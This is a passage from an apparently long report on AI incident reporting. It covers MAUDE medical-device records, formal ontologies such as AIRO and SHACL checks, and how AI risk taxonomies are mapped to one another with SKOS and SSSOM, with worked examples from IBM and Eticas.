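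MAUDE classifies each report as a death, an injury or a malfunction. The 943 reports included two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report contained any sign that the monitor was responsible. A third report described a heart scan that wrongly suggested a patient was fine, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. That report is classified as an injury, although the manufacturer found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Someone who counted only the event types would misinterpret all three cases.

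Some AI failures don't fit into an event report. Babic and colleagues give an example in which a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The device is badly miscalibrated, but nobody could tell from one patient. The same is true of a device that works less well for one ethnic group, or one that gets worse as a hospital's patients change. A new code for these problems wouldn't be enough, because there is no event to attach it to. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA a quarterly report if they have changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device.

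The FDA also has more detailed problem codes, which match the IMDRF codes for medical devices. These can describe at least part of an AI failure, because they include categories for software faults, wrong outputs and device use. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used this match to combine MAUDE reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Two people coded the European notices separately, with a kappa of 0.80, which is much better than most results for AI incidents. After the team removed duplicates, 179 of the 686 notices remained.

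They then checked how many of 903 AI devices had been the subject of a recall:

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and the European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

An American official who looked only at MAUDE would have missed 25 devices with European safety notices, seven of which were recalled. This is the best evidence here that combining records reveals something useful, but the numbers are small. The team recorded only whether a device had ever appeared in either source by August 2024, so some of the notices may have announced a recall rather than warned of one early. In a model that adjusted for other differences between devices, those in both sources had no clearly higher risk than those in the European notices alone. The team found the records by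 searching for device and manufacturer names, and the shared codes helped only to compare the problems afterwards.

Even finding AI medical devices in regulatory databases is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard naming systems for medical devices lack terms for AI. The FDA keeps a separate list, but Ong and colleagues doubt that every device on it belongs there. For their reviews, they had to start with devices they already knew and look for others with similar product codes. The same device can also have different names in different countries. Approvals, injuries and recalls are often in separate databases, which makes safety signals harder to detect.

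Researchers can therefore get quite different totals from MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports about 36 devices, roughly half of Babic and colleagues' total. The two studies probably used different lists of devices, so both figures may be correct. If the FDA marked AI devices in the database, researchers could start from the same list.

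### Missing reports, usage figures and technical detail

Better categories can't help with failures that nobody reports. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons why hospital staff don't report them: they don't realise that a device contributed to the harm, they don't know how to report it, or reporting isn't part of the hospital's culture. Outside medicine the gaps are probably larger. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built from news stories capture only a fraction of the harm from AI, and favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow, widespread ones.

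Analysts also lack the usage figures they need to tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous or is just being used more. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of AI safety in healthcare, found no single estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for how much people use the technology.

Reports with too little detail may be the most serious problem for engineers. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. The AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (35%) didn't contain enough information to tell, so a coder would have no basis for labelling them under any set of categories.

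AIID has tried to get more detail by inviting developers and deployers to respond to incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response since the scheme began. They contrast this with the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving vehicle. Public investigators published detailed findings on that crash, and a researcher used these and other accounts to identify 24 separate sources of risk. Engineers may have learned more from that one well-investigated crash than from dozens of news stories with matching labels.

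Clear reports can also achieve little. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes how its authors, who are doctors, repeatedly told the FDA and manufacturers about safety problems with certain catheters, which don't involve AI. As far as they know, the FDA's only response was to acknowledge their reports in writing, although manufacturers did adopt some of their suggestions. The doctors knew the problem was recurring, so a better category wouldn't have made much difference.

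Together, these gaps probably prevent more learning than mismatched labels do. In the liver example, using two labels halved the number of reports under each. If doctors had reported only one case in ten, under-reporting had removed 90% of the cases before any coder saw them. However, the two problems make each other worse. If the database had held 40 reports of liver damage for the new drug instead of four, the reports under either label would have been enough to flag it. Splitting reports between labels matters when they are scarce, as they are for most kinds of AI failure. Labels are also much easier to change than the law or a hospital's culture.

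None of these studies measures how much safety learning AI developers have lost because categories don't match. Researchers could estimate it by looking back at failures now recognised as repeats, such as chatbots that encouraged self-harm. They would order the reports by publication date and note when the third one appeared under each database's own label. Then they would pool the reports, remove duplicates, apply a common label and note when the third one appeared. The difference would be the delay caused by splitting the records. They would have to hide later reports from whoever assigns the common label, because it's much easier to choose the right category once you know what went wrong.

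## What does a formal ontology add to a list of categories?

An ontology can record how the pharmacy chatbot, its advice and the customer's injury relate to each other, which a label such as "false medical information" doesn't show. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and tried it on two cases from AIAAIC.

### Classes, individuals, relations and axioms

| Part | What it is | In the pharmacy case |
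|---|---|---|
| Class | A kind of thing | AI system; person |
| Individual | One particular thing | The pharmacy chain's chatbot |
| Relation | A way in which two things can relate | "Has AI subject", which links an AI system to someone it affects |
| Axiom | A rule that always holds | Nothing is both an AI system and a person |

A taxonomy usually has only one relation between its classes, "is a kind of", while an ontology can have as many relations as its editors need. Coders use these relations to write a record as a set of three-part statements, such as "the chatbot – has AI subject – the customer". Statements that mention the same thing are linked, so a full record forms a network, or graph.

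A reasoner is a program that applies the axioms to these statements to derive new statements and find contradictions. Suppose a coder enters the statement above backwards, as "the customer – has AI subject – the chatbot". Under the rules in the online specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, anything that has an AI subject is an AI system, so the reasoner will infer that the customer is an AI system. If the ontology also contains the axiom in the table, and the record describes the customer as a person, the reasoner will report a contradiction. Without that axiom, it will report no error, and the customer will turn up in searches for AI systems.

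### An inference in five lines

AIRO distinguishes a consequence, which is the direct outcome of a risk, from an impact, which is the effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment. Its rules allow this inference:

1. Rule: anything that has an impact is a consequence.
2. Rule: anything that is at the other end of a "has impact" link is an impact.
3. Rule: every impact is also a consequence.
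4. Entered by the coder: the overdose – has impact – the hospital stay.
5. Inferred by the software: the overdose is a consequence, and the hospital stay is both an impact and a consequence.

The coder linked two events and chose no category for either. A search for consequences will still find both, and a search for impacts will find the hospital stay. Deriving the categories from the links also keeps the two consistent across thousands of records, which might not happen if coders entered both by hand.

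### Unknown facts and missing fields

Ontology reasoners usually make the open-world assumption, which means that they treat anything missing from a record as unknown. Many databases treat it as false instead, which is reasonable for something like a railway timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run. The open-world assumption suits AI incidents better, because a news story that mentions no injuries doesn't show that nobody was hurt.

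The same assumption makes a reasoner useless for finding incomplete reports. Suppose an axiom states that every AI incident involves a deployer, and a report doesn't name one. The reasoner will infer that an unnamed deployer exists and won't report an error, although an editor would want to send the report back.

Editors therefore need a separate tool, such as the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted SHACL in July 2017, and W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* is a draft successor. A SHACL "shape" is a list of requirements for a record. According to Dublin Core's *Shapes Constraint Language*, a shape can specify how many values a field needs, what type of data it holds and what pattern the text must follow. An AI database could require each report to have at least one deployer and a valid date. A SHACL check would list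 the reports that fail, but it wouldn't detect a report that names the wrong deployer.

SHACL checks one graph at a time, so a common workaround for pooled records is to merge their graphs first. Chiem Dao and Debruyne (2025), in *From RDF Graph Validation to RDF Dataset Validation with SHACL-DS*, point out that merging loses track of where each statement came from. If AIID's record of a crash has a date and AIAAIC's doesn't, the merged record will pass a check for a date, which hides the gap in AIAAIC's. If the two disagree about how many people were hurt, the merged record won't show which database gave which number. The paper proposes an extension of SHACL that checks several graphs without merging them.

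### Is a hazard an event, a situation or a property?

Some ontologies cover only the most general kinds of thing, such as objects, events and properties. Anyone who builds a specialised ontology on one of these has to decide which kind each concept belongs to, which is harder than it may seem for "hazard".

Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues worked through the choice for railways and similar systems in *An Ontological Interpretation of the Hazard Concept for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017). In their Hazard Ontology, a hazard is a situation and a mishap is an event. The ontology also includes dispositions, which are properties that show only in certain circumstances, as a glass's fragility does when someone drops it. The table gives their train example and applies the same concepts to a driverless car.

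| Concept | Kind | Train | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator factor | Disposition | The driver is susceptible to glare | The camera can't recognise red lights at dusk |
| Initiating event | Event | The driver fails to slow down for a red light | The car runs a red light |
| Hazard | Situation | The train is heading for a crossing with cars on it | The car is heading for a pedestrian |
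| Mishap | Event | The train hits a car | The car hits the pedestrian |

Any injuries are an outcome of the mishap, so they need a separate entry. The ISO sense of "hazard", a source of harm, fits the first row of the table. The OECD would use the word for the second row if the car hit nobody, while Zhou and colleagues use it for the third. The ontology can't show which usage is right, but stating which row a database counts would spare its users much confusion.

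Zhou and colleagues tried their concepts on 45 hazard descriptions from a passenger train project and found that some were not hazards by their definition. "Fall from moving train" describes a mishap. "Harmful chemicals" leaves out who might come into contact with the chemicals and how. A train stuck on the line is dangerous only if another train is coming, so describing it as a hazard would mislead engineers on a line with a single train.

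They also noticed that a stuck train and an object on the track fit the same pattern, in which something moving hits an obstacle. The train is the obstacle in the first case and the moving object in the second. Finding such patterns could help AI databases recognise repeated failures. But the team did the sorting itself and gives examples instead of counts, so its test doesn't show that other analysts would find the same patterns.

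Specialists also disagree about which kinds to use. In *Ontological Foundation of Hazards and Risks in STAMP*, Ahmad, Kostov and colleagues describe an aviation ontology they built with help from Prague Airport and an aircraft maintenance company. They treat birds near a runway as a hazard and a collision with a bird as a loss event. A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper complained that it called a hazard a set of conditions in one place and a disposition in another.

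"Risk" is no easier to define. Donato and Barton (2025), in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, use the example of Paul, who walks under an unstable ceiling. They argue that the risk is a role, which the ceiling has only while Paul is underneath and doesn't want to get hurt. Some ontologists would instead say the risk is the ceiling's instability, a disposition that exists whether or not anyone is in the room.

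Version 1.0 of AIRO, described by Golpayegani in *AIRO*, defined a risk as an uncertain event, but the current specification defines it as a "state of uncertainty". Under the old definition, a search for events would have returned risks that never materialised along with harms that had happened. The identifier for "risk" stayed the same, so a record that uses it could have either meaning unless it also gives the version.

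### AIRO's model of Uber's driver identity check

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the current AIRO, which has 56 classes and 61 relations. About half of AIRO's main diagram describes an AI system and its use, including its purpose, its developer and the people it affects. The other half describes the system's risks. The team took definitions from the EU's AI Act, and from ISO standards where the Act had none.

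One of its test cases is AIAAIC's record of Uber's Real-Time ID Check, which used face recognition to confirm that the person driving was the registered driver. Drivers whom the system failed to recognise twice in a row risked losing their contract and licences. Several drivers from ethnic minorities reported that it had failed to verify them.

The right-hand column of this table comes from *AIRO*, an earlier paper by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis that sets out the case concept by concept.

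| Concept | Meaning in AIRO | Uber's identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk | Bias in the algorithm's training |
| Risk | A state of uncertainty that could lead to harm | Inaccuracy in identifying Black, Asian and minority ethnic drivers |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of the risk | The system failed to identify some of these drivers |
| Impact | The effect on people, society or the environment | Unfair dismissal |
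| Risk control | A measure to detect, reduce or remove any of the above | Manual review |

In the graph, each row links to the next. The bias is a source of the inaccuracy, the failed checks are the consequence of the inaccuracy, and dismissal is the impact of the failed checks. The graph also links dismissal to the area it affects, non-discrimination. The team left the severity blank because the sources didn't give enough information.

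These links are more useful when a case involves several risks. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. In AIRO's model of VioGén, the two risks are that the prediction is wrong and that officers trust it too much. Officers could raise a score by hand, which is a control for the first risk. The model lists no control for the second, and an external audit found that officers mostly accepted the score despite warning signs. A spreadsheet with one column for risks and another for controls would show two risks and one control, but not which risk the control was for. The table in the 2022 paper needed numbered entries to show this.

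The 2022 version also classed Uber's manual review and the officers' power to change a score as human oversight. A search for that class would find both cases, although one concerns employment and the other policing. A researcher could then ask why a human check hadn't protected people in either case. A good taxonomy of safeguards would allow the same search, so this benefit doesn't strictly require an ontology.

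A more basic limitation for incident databases is that AIRO's specification has no class for an incident. The Uber graph describes a system and what it can do to a group of drivers, but it doesn't record which driver lost work, on what date, or how many others did. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) explains that the distinction matters because likelihood applies to types of event, not to individual events, which have already happened. A database that adopted AIRO would need to add a class for single incidents, with dates and identifiers, before anyone could count them.

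The graph also records "bias in the algorithm's training" as a fact. A coder using GMF would have to mark such a cause as known or potential. AIRO has a field for likelihood, but this field records the chance that something will happen, not how strong the evidence is.

### VAIR and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

AIRO used to be much larger, with 276 classes in 2022, because it included detailed lists of purposes, techniques and sources of risk. The AI Act went through seven versions between April 2021 and July 2024, and the team found that the details kept changing while the main concepts hardly did. So they moved the details into a companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which now has 402 classes. Maintainers can add a new source of risk to VAIR without changing AIRO.

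VAIR lists 118 purposes for AI systems and 44 risk sources, but only five impacts and four consequences. This suits its original use, because whether a system counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act depends largely on its purpose. An incident database needs more detail on impacts and consequences than on purposes and risk sources. A newer taxonomy based on AIAAIC's would be a better starting point, since it divides harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories, as Golpayegani and colleagues note.

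A W3C community group has since added both to its Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a set of machine-readable terms that originally covered the EU's data protection law. The group created extensions for AI and the AI Act, and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk. A company can now describe its use of personal data and its AI systems with one vocabulary. W3C hosts the group but hasn't made the DPV an official standard.

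The group's members had to accept each concept, which Golpayegani and colleagues count as a further check on their work. The check is useful but not independent. *AI Technology Concepts* (2026), the DPV's AI extension, lists Golpayegani and Pandit as authors, and Pandit also edited it. *Risk Extension*, by Esteves, Golpayegani and colleagues, has a broader team that includes people from two companies and several universities.

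### What the evaluation tested

Golpayegani and colleagues modelled three cases: Uber, VioGén and an invented system called Proctify, which watches students for signs of cheating in online exams. They chose the two real cases partly because detailed documentation was available, so the test doesn't show how well AIRO works with the sparse news reports that describe most AI incidents. They present the cases as illustrations and acknowledge that the set is small.

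They also ran two reasoners on the ontologies to check for contradictions. Passing this test is necessary, but an ontology that passes can still be wrong. For example, AIRO's online specification lists hardware platforms as the permitted values of the relation for the place where someone uses an AI system. Software that followed this rule would infer that a school where someone uses an AI system is a piece of computer hardware. Version 1.0 had the correct rule, so this is probably a copying error and may affect only the web page. A reasoner would not detect the error unless an axiom stated that no place is a hardware platform.

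A program that scans ontologies for common mistakes flagged AIRO for lacking some axioms of this kind. The team explains that some classes can share members. In the Uber case, for instance, a driver both uses the system and is subject to it. That is a good reason to let those two classes overlap, but every missing axiom leaves some mistakes that software can't catch. Another scanner gave both ontologies full marks for being easy to find, open and reusable, but those marks don't show that the categories work.

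As further evidence, the team counted how other researchers had used the two papers that introduced AIRO and VAIR. A work can appear in more than one row of the table.

| How the citing work used the paper | AIRO paper | VAIR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Works analysed | 63 | 58 |
| Mentioned it as related work | 36 | 23 |
| Cited it for background | 9 | 21 |
| Reused the ontology | 22 (35%) | 8 (14%) |
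| Reused its legal analysis | 3 | 14 |

The reported total of 121 works seems to count ten twice because they cite both papers. "Reuse" here also includes works that only borrowed concepts from the documentation. The team excluded the first author's citations of her own work but not those of her co-authors, and Pandit co-wrote one of the works that reused AIRO. Even so, 22 is a respectable number for a specialised ontology. The 22 include work by IBM and by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, who put definitions from AIRO and VAIR into prompts for language models that analysed the harms in AI incidents.

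### Would two coders draw the same graph?

Golpayegani and colleagues didn't test whether independent coders would produce the same graph from the same reports. This is the most serious gap in the evaluation, because building a graph involves more decisions that coders could disagree about than choosing a single label. In the Uber case, the risk is inaccuracy in identifying certain drivers, and the consequence is nearly the same: a failure to identify some of them. Another coder might reasonably enter the loss of the contract as the consequence and the loss of income as the impact. A search for impacts on income would then find only one of the two versions of the case.

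Even the team's own papers describe the affected drivers differently, as Black, Asian and minority ethnic in 2022 and as "ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups" in 2026.

Two coders who agree on most individual statements can still often produce different graphs. If they agree on each statement 90% of the time and their disagreements are independent, their graphs of ten statements will be identical in only about 35% of cases (0.9^10). Researchers could measure actual agreement by having several people code the same 50 reports and calculating the share of statements that match. They should also check the links separately from the labels, since the links are the main thing an ontology adds.

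The evaluation also didn't test whether people can answer a safety question better with pooled records in AIRO's format than with existing records. Sidhu and colleagues argue that finding patterns across many incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system, and they say that analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. AIRO could supply part of that system, but modelling three cases separately can't show that it would help.

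A fair test would have three teams answer the same question, such as "In which incidents did a human check fail to prevent harm?" One team would search a graph of several hundred incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, another would use the databases' existing labels, and the third would have a language model read all the original reports. The third method matters because a model can now read all of AIID at modest cost. If it found as many relevant incidents as the graph search, an ontology would have to be justified by other advantages, such as giving the same answer every time and showing which statements led to it.

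### Can formal rules settle disagreements about values or law?

The main objection to ontologies in this field is that disagreements about AI incidents often come from different values or different readings of the law, which precise definitions can't resolve. Research on risk supports this objection. In Donato and Barton's example, an unstable ceiling is a risk for Paul but an opportunity for his enemy Vladimir, who would like it to crush him. *The Common Ontology of Value and Risk* (Sales, Baião and colleagues, 2018) concludes that risk can't be defined without reference to what someone values.

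AIRO uses the AI Act's definition of risk, which covers only harm, rather than the ISO definition, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. An automated reasoner could not have made that choice, and a company that weighs risks against opportunities might prefer the ISO definition.

Legal questions also require human judgment. The 2022 paper concluded that Uber's system was high-risk both because it identified people biometrically and because it affected their employment. The 2026 paper, written after the Act had become law, gives only the employment ground. The software could apply either version of the rule, but someone had to decide whether confirming a driver's identity counts as "biometric identification".

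A formal rule can also fail to express what its author meant. In 2022 the team wrote a SHACL check to flag systems whose purpose is biometric identification. As published, the check flags a system if every purpose in its record is of that type. It would therefore miss a system with biometric identification as one of two purposes, and it would wrongly flag a system with no recorded purpose, because an empty record passes the test. A lawyer who read only the check's description would be unlikely to notice either problem.

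The best reply to the objection is that an ontology can show people exactly where they disagree. Suppose software applied California's definition, clause by clause, to the facts of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. It could rule out three of the four clauses by itself, but it would return no result for the clause on deception until someone entered a judgement on whether the breach showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If two lawyers entered different judgements, they would at least know that this was their only disagreement.

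A formal ontology helps by making disagreements clear, probably more in law than in engineering, because legal definitions already have clauses that someone can turn into rules. The benefit depends on people wanting that clarity, and a company that fears a lawsuit may not want it.

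## How well can one taxonomy be translated into another?

Organisations can combine their records without a shared ontology if somebody publishes a mapping between their categories. Many mappings are just two columns of matching terms, as Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues point out in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (2022). Such a list might pair "wrong dose" with "false medical information" without showing that the first is a narrower category than the second.

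### Five ways for categories to match

The usual terms for describing a match come from SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), a W3C standard for publishing taxonomies in machine-readable form. The *SKOS Reference* defines five relations, which the table illustrates with invented categories.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Interchangeable in a wide range of searches | "Wrong dose" and "dosing error" |
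| Close | Interchangeable in some searches | "False medical information" and "unsafe health advice" |
| Broad | The second category is broader | "Wrong dose" to "false medical information" |
| Narrow | The second category is narrower | "False medical information" to "wrong dose" |
| Related | Associated, but neither contains the other | "Wrong dose" and "overdose" |

"Broad" and "narrow" describe the second category, so editors can easily enter them backwards.

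Two categories can be mapped as an exact match even if they don't match perfectly. SSSOM's *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide for people who write mappings, tells them to decide how much error the intended use can tolerate. A few irrelevant results are acceptable for a researcher looking for examples, but not in a hospital system that recommends drugs. One careful editor could therefore grade a pair of categories as exact while another grades the same pair as close. The guide advises against using "close" in practice because, taken literally, it would fit most pairs.

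### What a mapping file should record

SKOS has no place to record how sure someone was about a match. Matentzoglu and colleagues created the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) to add this kind of information. An SSSOM file is a plain table with one row for each match. The version they describe requires four things: the two categories, the relation between them, and how someone arrived at the match. Most other fields are optional. A row for the pharmacy example might contain the following:

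| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First category | "Wrong dose", version 2 |
| Relation | Broad |
| Second category | "False medical information", version 1 |
| Method | Human judgement |
| Author | The editor's name and identifier |
| Reviewer | None yet |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Comment | Some wrong doses may come from faulty pumps, which give no information |

The comment is most useful to anyone reusing the mapping, because it describes the cases in which the match would fail. The version numbers show when someone needs to check the match again.

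Editors can also record that two categories do not match. Rogue Scholar's *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* gives the example of xanthene, a small molecule, and xanthan gum, a much larger one with a similar name. If a row rejects the match, software can avoid pairing them. AI databases could use such a row for "hazard", which means different things to the OECD and to engineers.

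### Chaining one match to another

If category A matches B, and B matches C, software could infer that A matches C. W3C declares this safe only for exact matches, because the small differences between close matches can add up over a chain.

SSSOM's *Applying Chaining Rules* is more permissive and also lets software chain broad matches, on the grounds that the result will nearly always be true. For example, if "wrong dose" falls under "false medical information", which falls under "misinformation", then "wrong dose" falls under "misinformation".

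A chain of matches can be unreliable if it goes up to a broader category and then down to a narrower one. For example, "wrong dose" and "faked video of a politician" could both fall under "misinformation", but there may be no incident that belongs to both. The table shows what can be inferred when categories in two taxonomies both match the same category in a third, here called the hub.

| From A to the hub | From the hub to B | What follows |
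|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | A and B match exactly |
| Exact | Broad | B is broader than A |
| Broad | Broad | B is broader than A |
| Close | Close | Nothing certain |
| Broad | Narrow | Nothing, and A and B may not overlap at all |
| Narrow | Broad | A and B overlap, because both contain the hub's category |

Chaining exact matches can produce wrong matches if some of the originals are mistaken. In *Lost in Translation* (2010), Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues chained matches between 151 biomedical vocabularies. About 94% of the original matches were correct. If mistakes were independent and any mistake spoiled a chain, about 88% of the chained matches would be correct (0.94 × 0.94). Experts who checked samples found that 92% were correct. For art and library vocabularies, the share of correct chained matches ranged from 74% to 90%.

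Chaining also found matches that comparing names would miss. For example, it linked "cranial skeleton" in one vocabulary to "skull" in another because a third listed both as synonyms of "cranium". These results are encouraging, but AI risk categories have less settled meanings than anatomical terms, so chains between them would probably be less reliable.

SSSOM's developers have since added a field that lists the matches software used to derive a new one. If an editor later withdraws one of the original matches, software can find every match derived from it.

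### One hub or thousands of pairs?

Connecting every pair of Slattery and colleagues' 74 taxonomies directly would take 2,701 mappings (74 × 73 ÷ 2), while mapping each to a common hub would take 74. Adding a 75th taxonomy would take one new mapping with a hub and 74 without one.

Mapping taxonomies through a hub could take far less labour than mapping them directly to one another. SSSOM's guide estimates that a careful human review takes 10 to 30 minutes per match. Suppose each taxonomy has 24 categories and each category needs one match in every mapping. At 20 minutes a match, the hub would take about 590 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. The direct mappings would take about 21,600 hours, or more than ten years. Quick checks of matches proposed by software take 10 to 100 seconds each, according to the guide, but are less reliable.

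Translating records through a hub loses any distinction that the hub doesn't include. If two databases both separate wrong doses from wrong diagnoses, but the hub has only "false medical information", records translated through the hub will lose that distinction, whereas a direct mapping would keep it. Adding every distinction from all 74 taxonomies to the hub would solve this, but coders would then face hundreds of overlapping categories.

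A hub could instead start with a few categories and add one whenever several taxonomies share a distinction it lacks. Pairs of databases that exchange many records could also keep a direct mapping for their most important categories.

### What a 60/40 split loses

Suppose a database has 60 incidents labelled "wrong dose" and 40 labelled "wrong diagnosis". The hub puts all 100 under "false medical information". This translation is correct because both original categories fall under the hub's category.

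Suppose another organisation wants to turn the hub's labels back into the original ones. It knows the overall split was 60/40, but not which incidents were which. If it labels all 100 "wrong dose", it will get 60 right. If it assigns the labels at random in the same proportions, the totals will be right, but it should expect only about 52 of the individual incidents to be labelled correctly (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

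Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the original label is once the translated one is known. For this category it is:

H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6) − (0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits per incident

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so the hub's label leaves almost that much uncertainty. If 99 of the 100 incidents had been wrong doses, the figure would be only 0.08, because a guess of "wrong dose" would nearly always be right. A figure of zero means the translation can be reversed without error.

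To get a figure for a whole database, an analyst weights the loss in each hub category by that category's share of the records. If these 100 incidents are part of a database of 1,000, and every other category translates perfectly, the average loss is about 0.1 bits per incident. This average understates the loss for someone studying medical chatbots, because all of it is in their category. Entropy also doesn't reflect that some distinctions matter much more for safety than others.

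The loss is easy to avoid if each record keeps its original label beside the translated one. A researcher can then search by the hub's broad category and use the original labels to separate the results.

### IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus

IBM has built a working set of open-source tools, Risk Atlas Nexus (now called AI Atlas Nexus), that links its own AI risk taxonomy to others. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes both the taxonomy and the tools. An ontology provides the common structure, and SSSOM tables record the matches between taxonomies. By 2026, the system included nine taxonomies and drew on AIRO for its concept of risk (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, *Risk Atlas Nexus*, 2026).

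A user describes a planned AI system, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. A language model picks out likely risks from the taxonomy the user chooses, and the user reviews them. Selecting "confabulation", for example, brings up its definition, the matching risks in other taxonomies, tests for it and ways to control it. A company can also load its own taxonomy and link it to the others.

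Links between taxonomies help people find guidance under an unfamiliar name. A developer who knows the problem as "hallucination" can find advice filed under "confabulation", the term used by NIST, the US standards agency. But the links need careful interpretation. The IBM page for hallucination that Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce lists confabulation and "overreliance" as related risks without showing how each is related. Confabulation means nearly the same thing as hallucination, while overreliance means that a user trusts the output too much. Someone who treated both as synonyms for hallucination would count false statements and misplaced trust as the same problem.

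Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but not how many of the matches are correct. The system connects descriptions of risks, so translating incident labels would be a different use of it.

### Following one Eticas category

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, has a taxonomy with 70 active subcategories and mappings to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, use the leak of personally identifiable information (PII) as their main example. They give "PII leakage" the following matches:

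| Framework | Matching concept | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | "Prevent PII leakage" | Exact |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The subdomain on privacy leaks | Exact |
| AIR 2024, a taxonomy based on regulations and company policies | The clause on PII | Exact |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Revealing personal information in output | Exact |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Data privacy | Close |
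| W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary | Unauthorised data disclosure | Close |
| EU AI Act | Article 15(5), on confidentiality attacks | Narrow |

An auditor who finds that a chatbot leaks email addresses can use this table to look up the relevant part of seven frameworks. That saves work, but some of the exact matches are doubtful.

A broad match would fit better than treating "Prevent PII leakage" as strictly equivalent to MIT's subdomain. Preventing leakage is an activity, while the leakage itself is a harm, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain elsewhere that they avoid treating the two as strictly equivalent. That is a good rule, which this match seems to break. MIT's subdomain also covers more than leaks. Its full name includes "correctly inferring sensitive information", so an AI system that works out someone's illness from their shopping would belong there even if it never saw a medical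 record.

Exact matches spread these problems because they chain. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The four exact matches in the table therefore imply six more between the other frameworks. Software could conclude that MIT's subdomain is equivalent to IBM's "revealing personal information in output", although a system can infer an illness without revealing it to anyone.

In version 3.0.0, Eticas then broadened the category to include confidential and proprietary information and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The old identifier redirects to the new one, so old links still work. But the category now also covers leaks of trade secrets, so its match to a clause on personal information can no longer be exact and should become narrow. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the matches for the old version and don't say whether anyone regraded them for the new one.

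The redirect also hides the change from someone who follows an old link. A count of "sensitive information leakage" could rise because it now includes trade secrets, even if leaks of personal data stayed the same. Recording the taxonomy's version with each match, as SSSOM allows, would at least alert readers to the change.

### Has anyone checked the Eticas mappings?

Eticas's own auditors maintain and review the mappings by hand, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe no outside review. They disclose that the company sells audits, which gives it an interest in how useful its taxonomy appears. A generous match makes an audit finding look relevant to more frameworks, so an independent check would be valuable even if the auditors were honest.

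The team seems to have avoided overstating how well the taxonomies match. The entry for unequal outcomes across protected groups has ten matches, none of them exact. The team also compared the taxonomy with NIST's 12 risk areas and reported that it fully covers seven and partly covers four. For intellectual property, they reported a gap rather than use a weak match.

Outsiders can check only part of Eticas' mapping. Its *Privacy & Confidentiality* page lists matching concepts without the relations between them, and Eticas keeps the citations behind individual matches internal. A machine-readable file from May 2026, before version 3.0.0, does contain relations, but at least one group of them looks wrong.

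In that file, Eticas gives "outcome disparities" a broad match to NIST's category for harmful bias, which is sensible because unequal outcomes are one kind of harmful bias. But it gives "representational harm", which covers stereotypes and similar content, a narrow match to the same category. Taken literally, this means that all harmful bias is a kind of representational harm. Software applying SSSOM's chaining rules would then infer that outcome disparities are also a kind of representational harm. Eticas can't have meant this, because it defines the two as separate groups.

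The most likely explanation is that someone entered "narrow" where they meant "broad". The mistake may no longer be in the current version, but it shows why mappings need testing. Software could have caught it by following the chains and listing every case where one Eticas group ended up inside another.

People would need to check for mistakes of judgement. Eticas could give two outside experts a sample of 100 pairs of categories without showing them its own answers, then publish how often the experts agreed with each other and with the company.

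### Can software do the matching?

Researchers judge automatic matching by precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct matches that the software finds. If two taxonomies have 24 true matches and a program proposes 20 matches, 15 of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is about 63%. Neither figure is enough alone. For example, a program can achieve high precision but low recall by proposing only the obvious matches.

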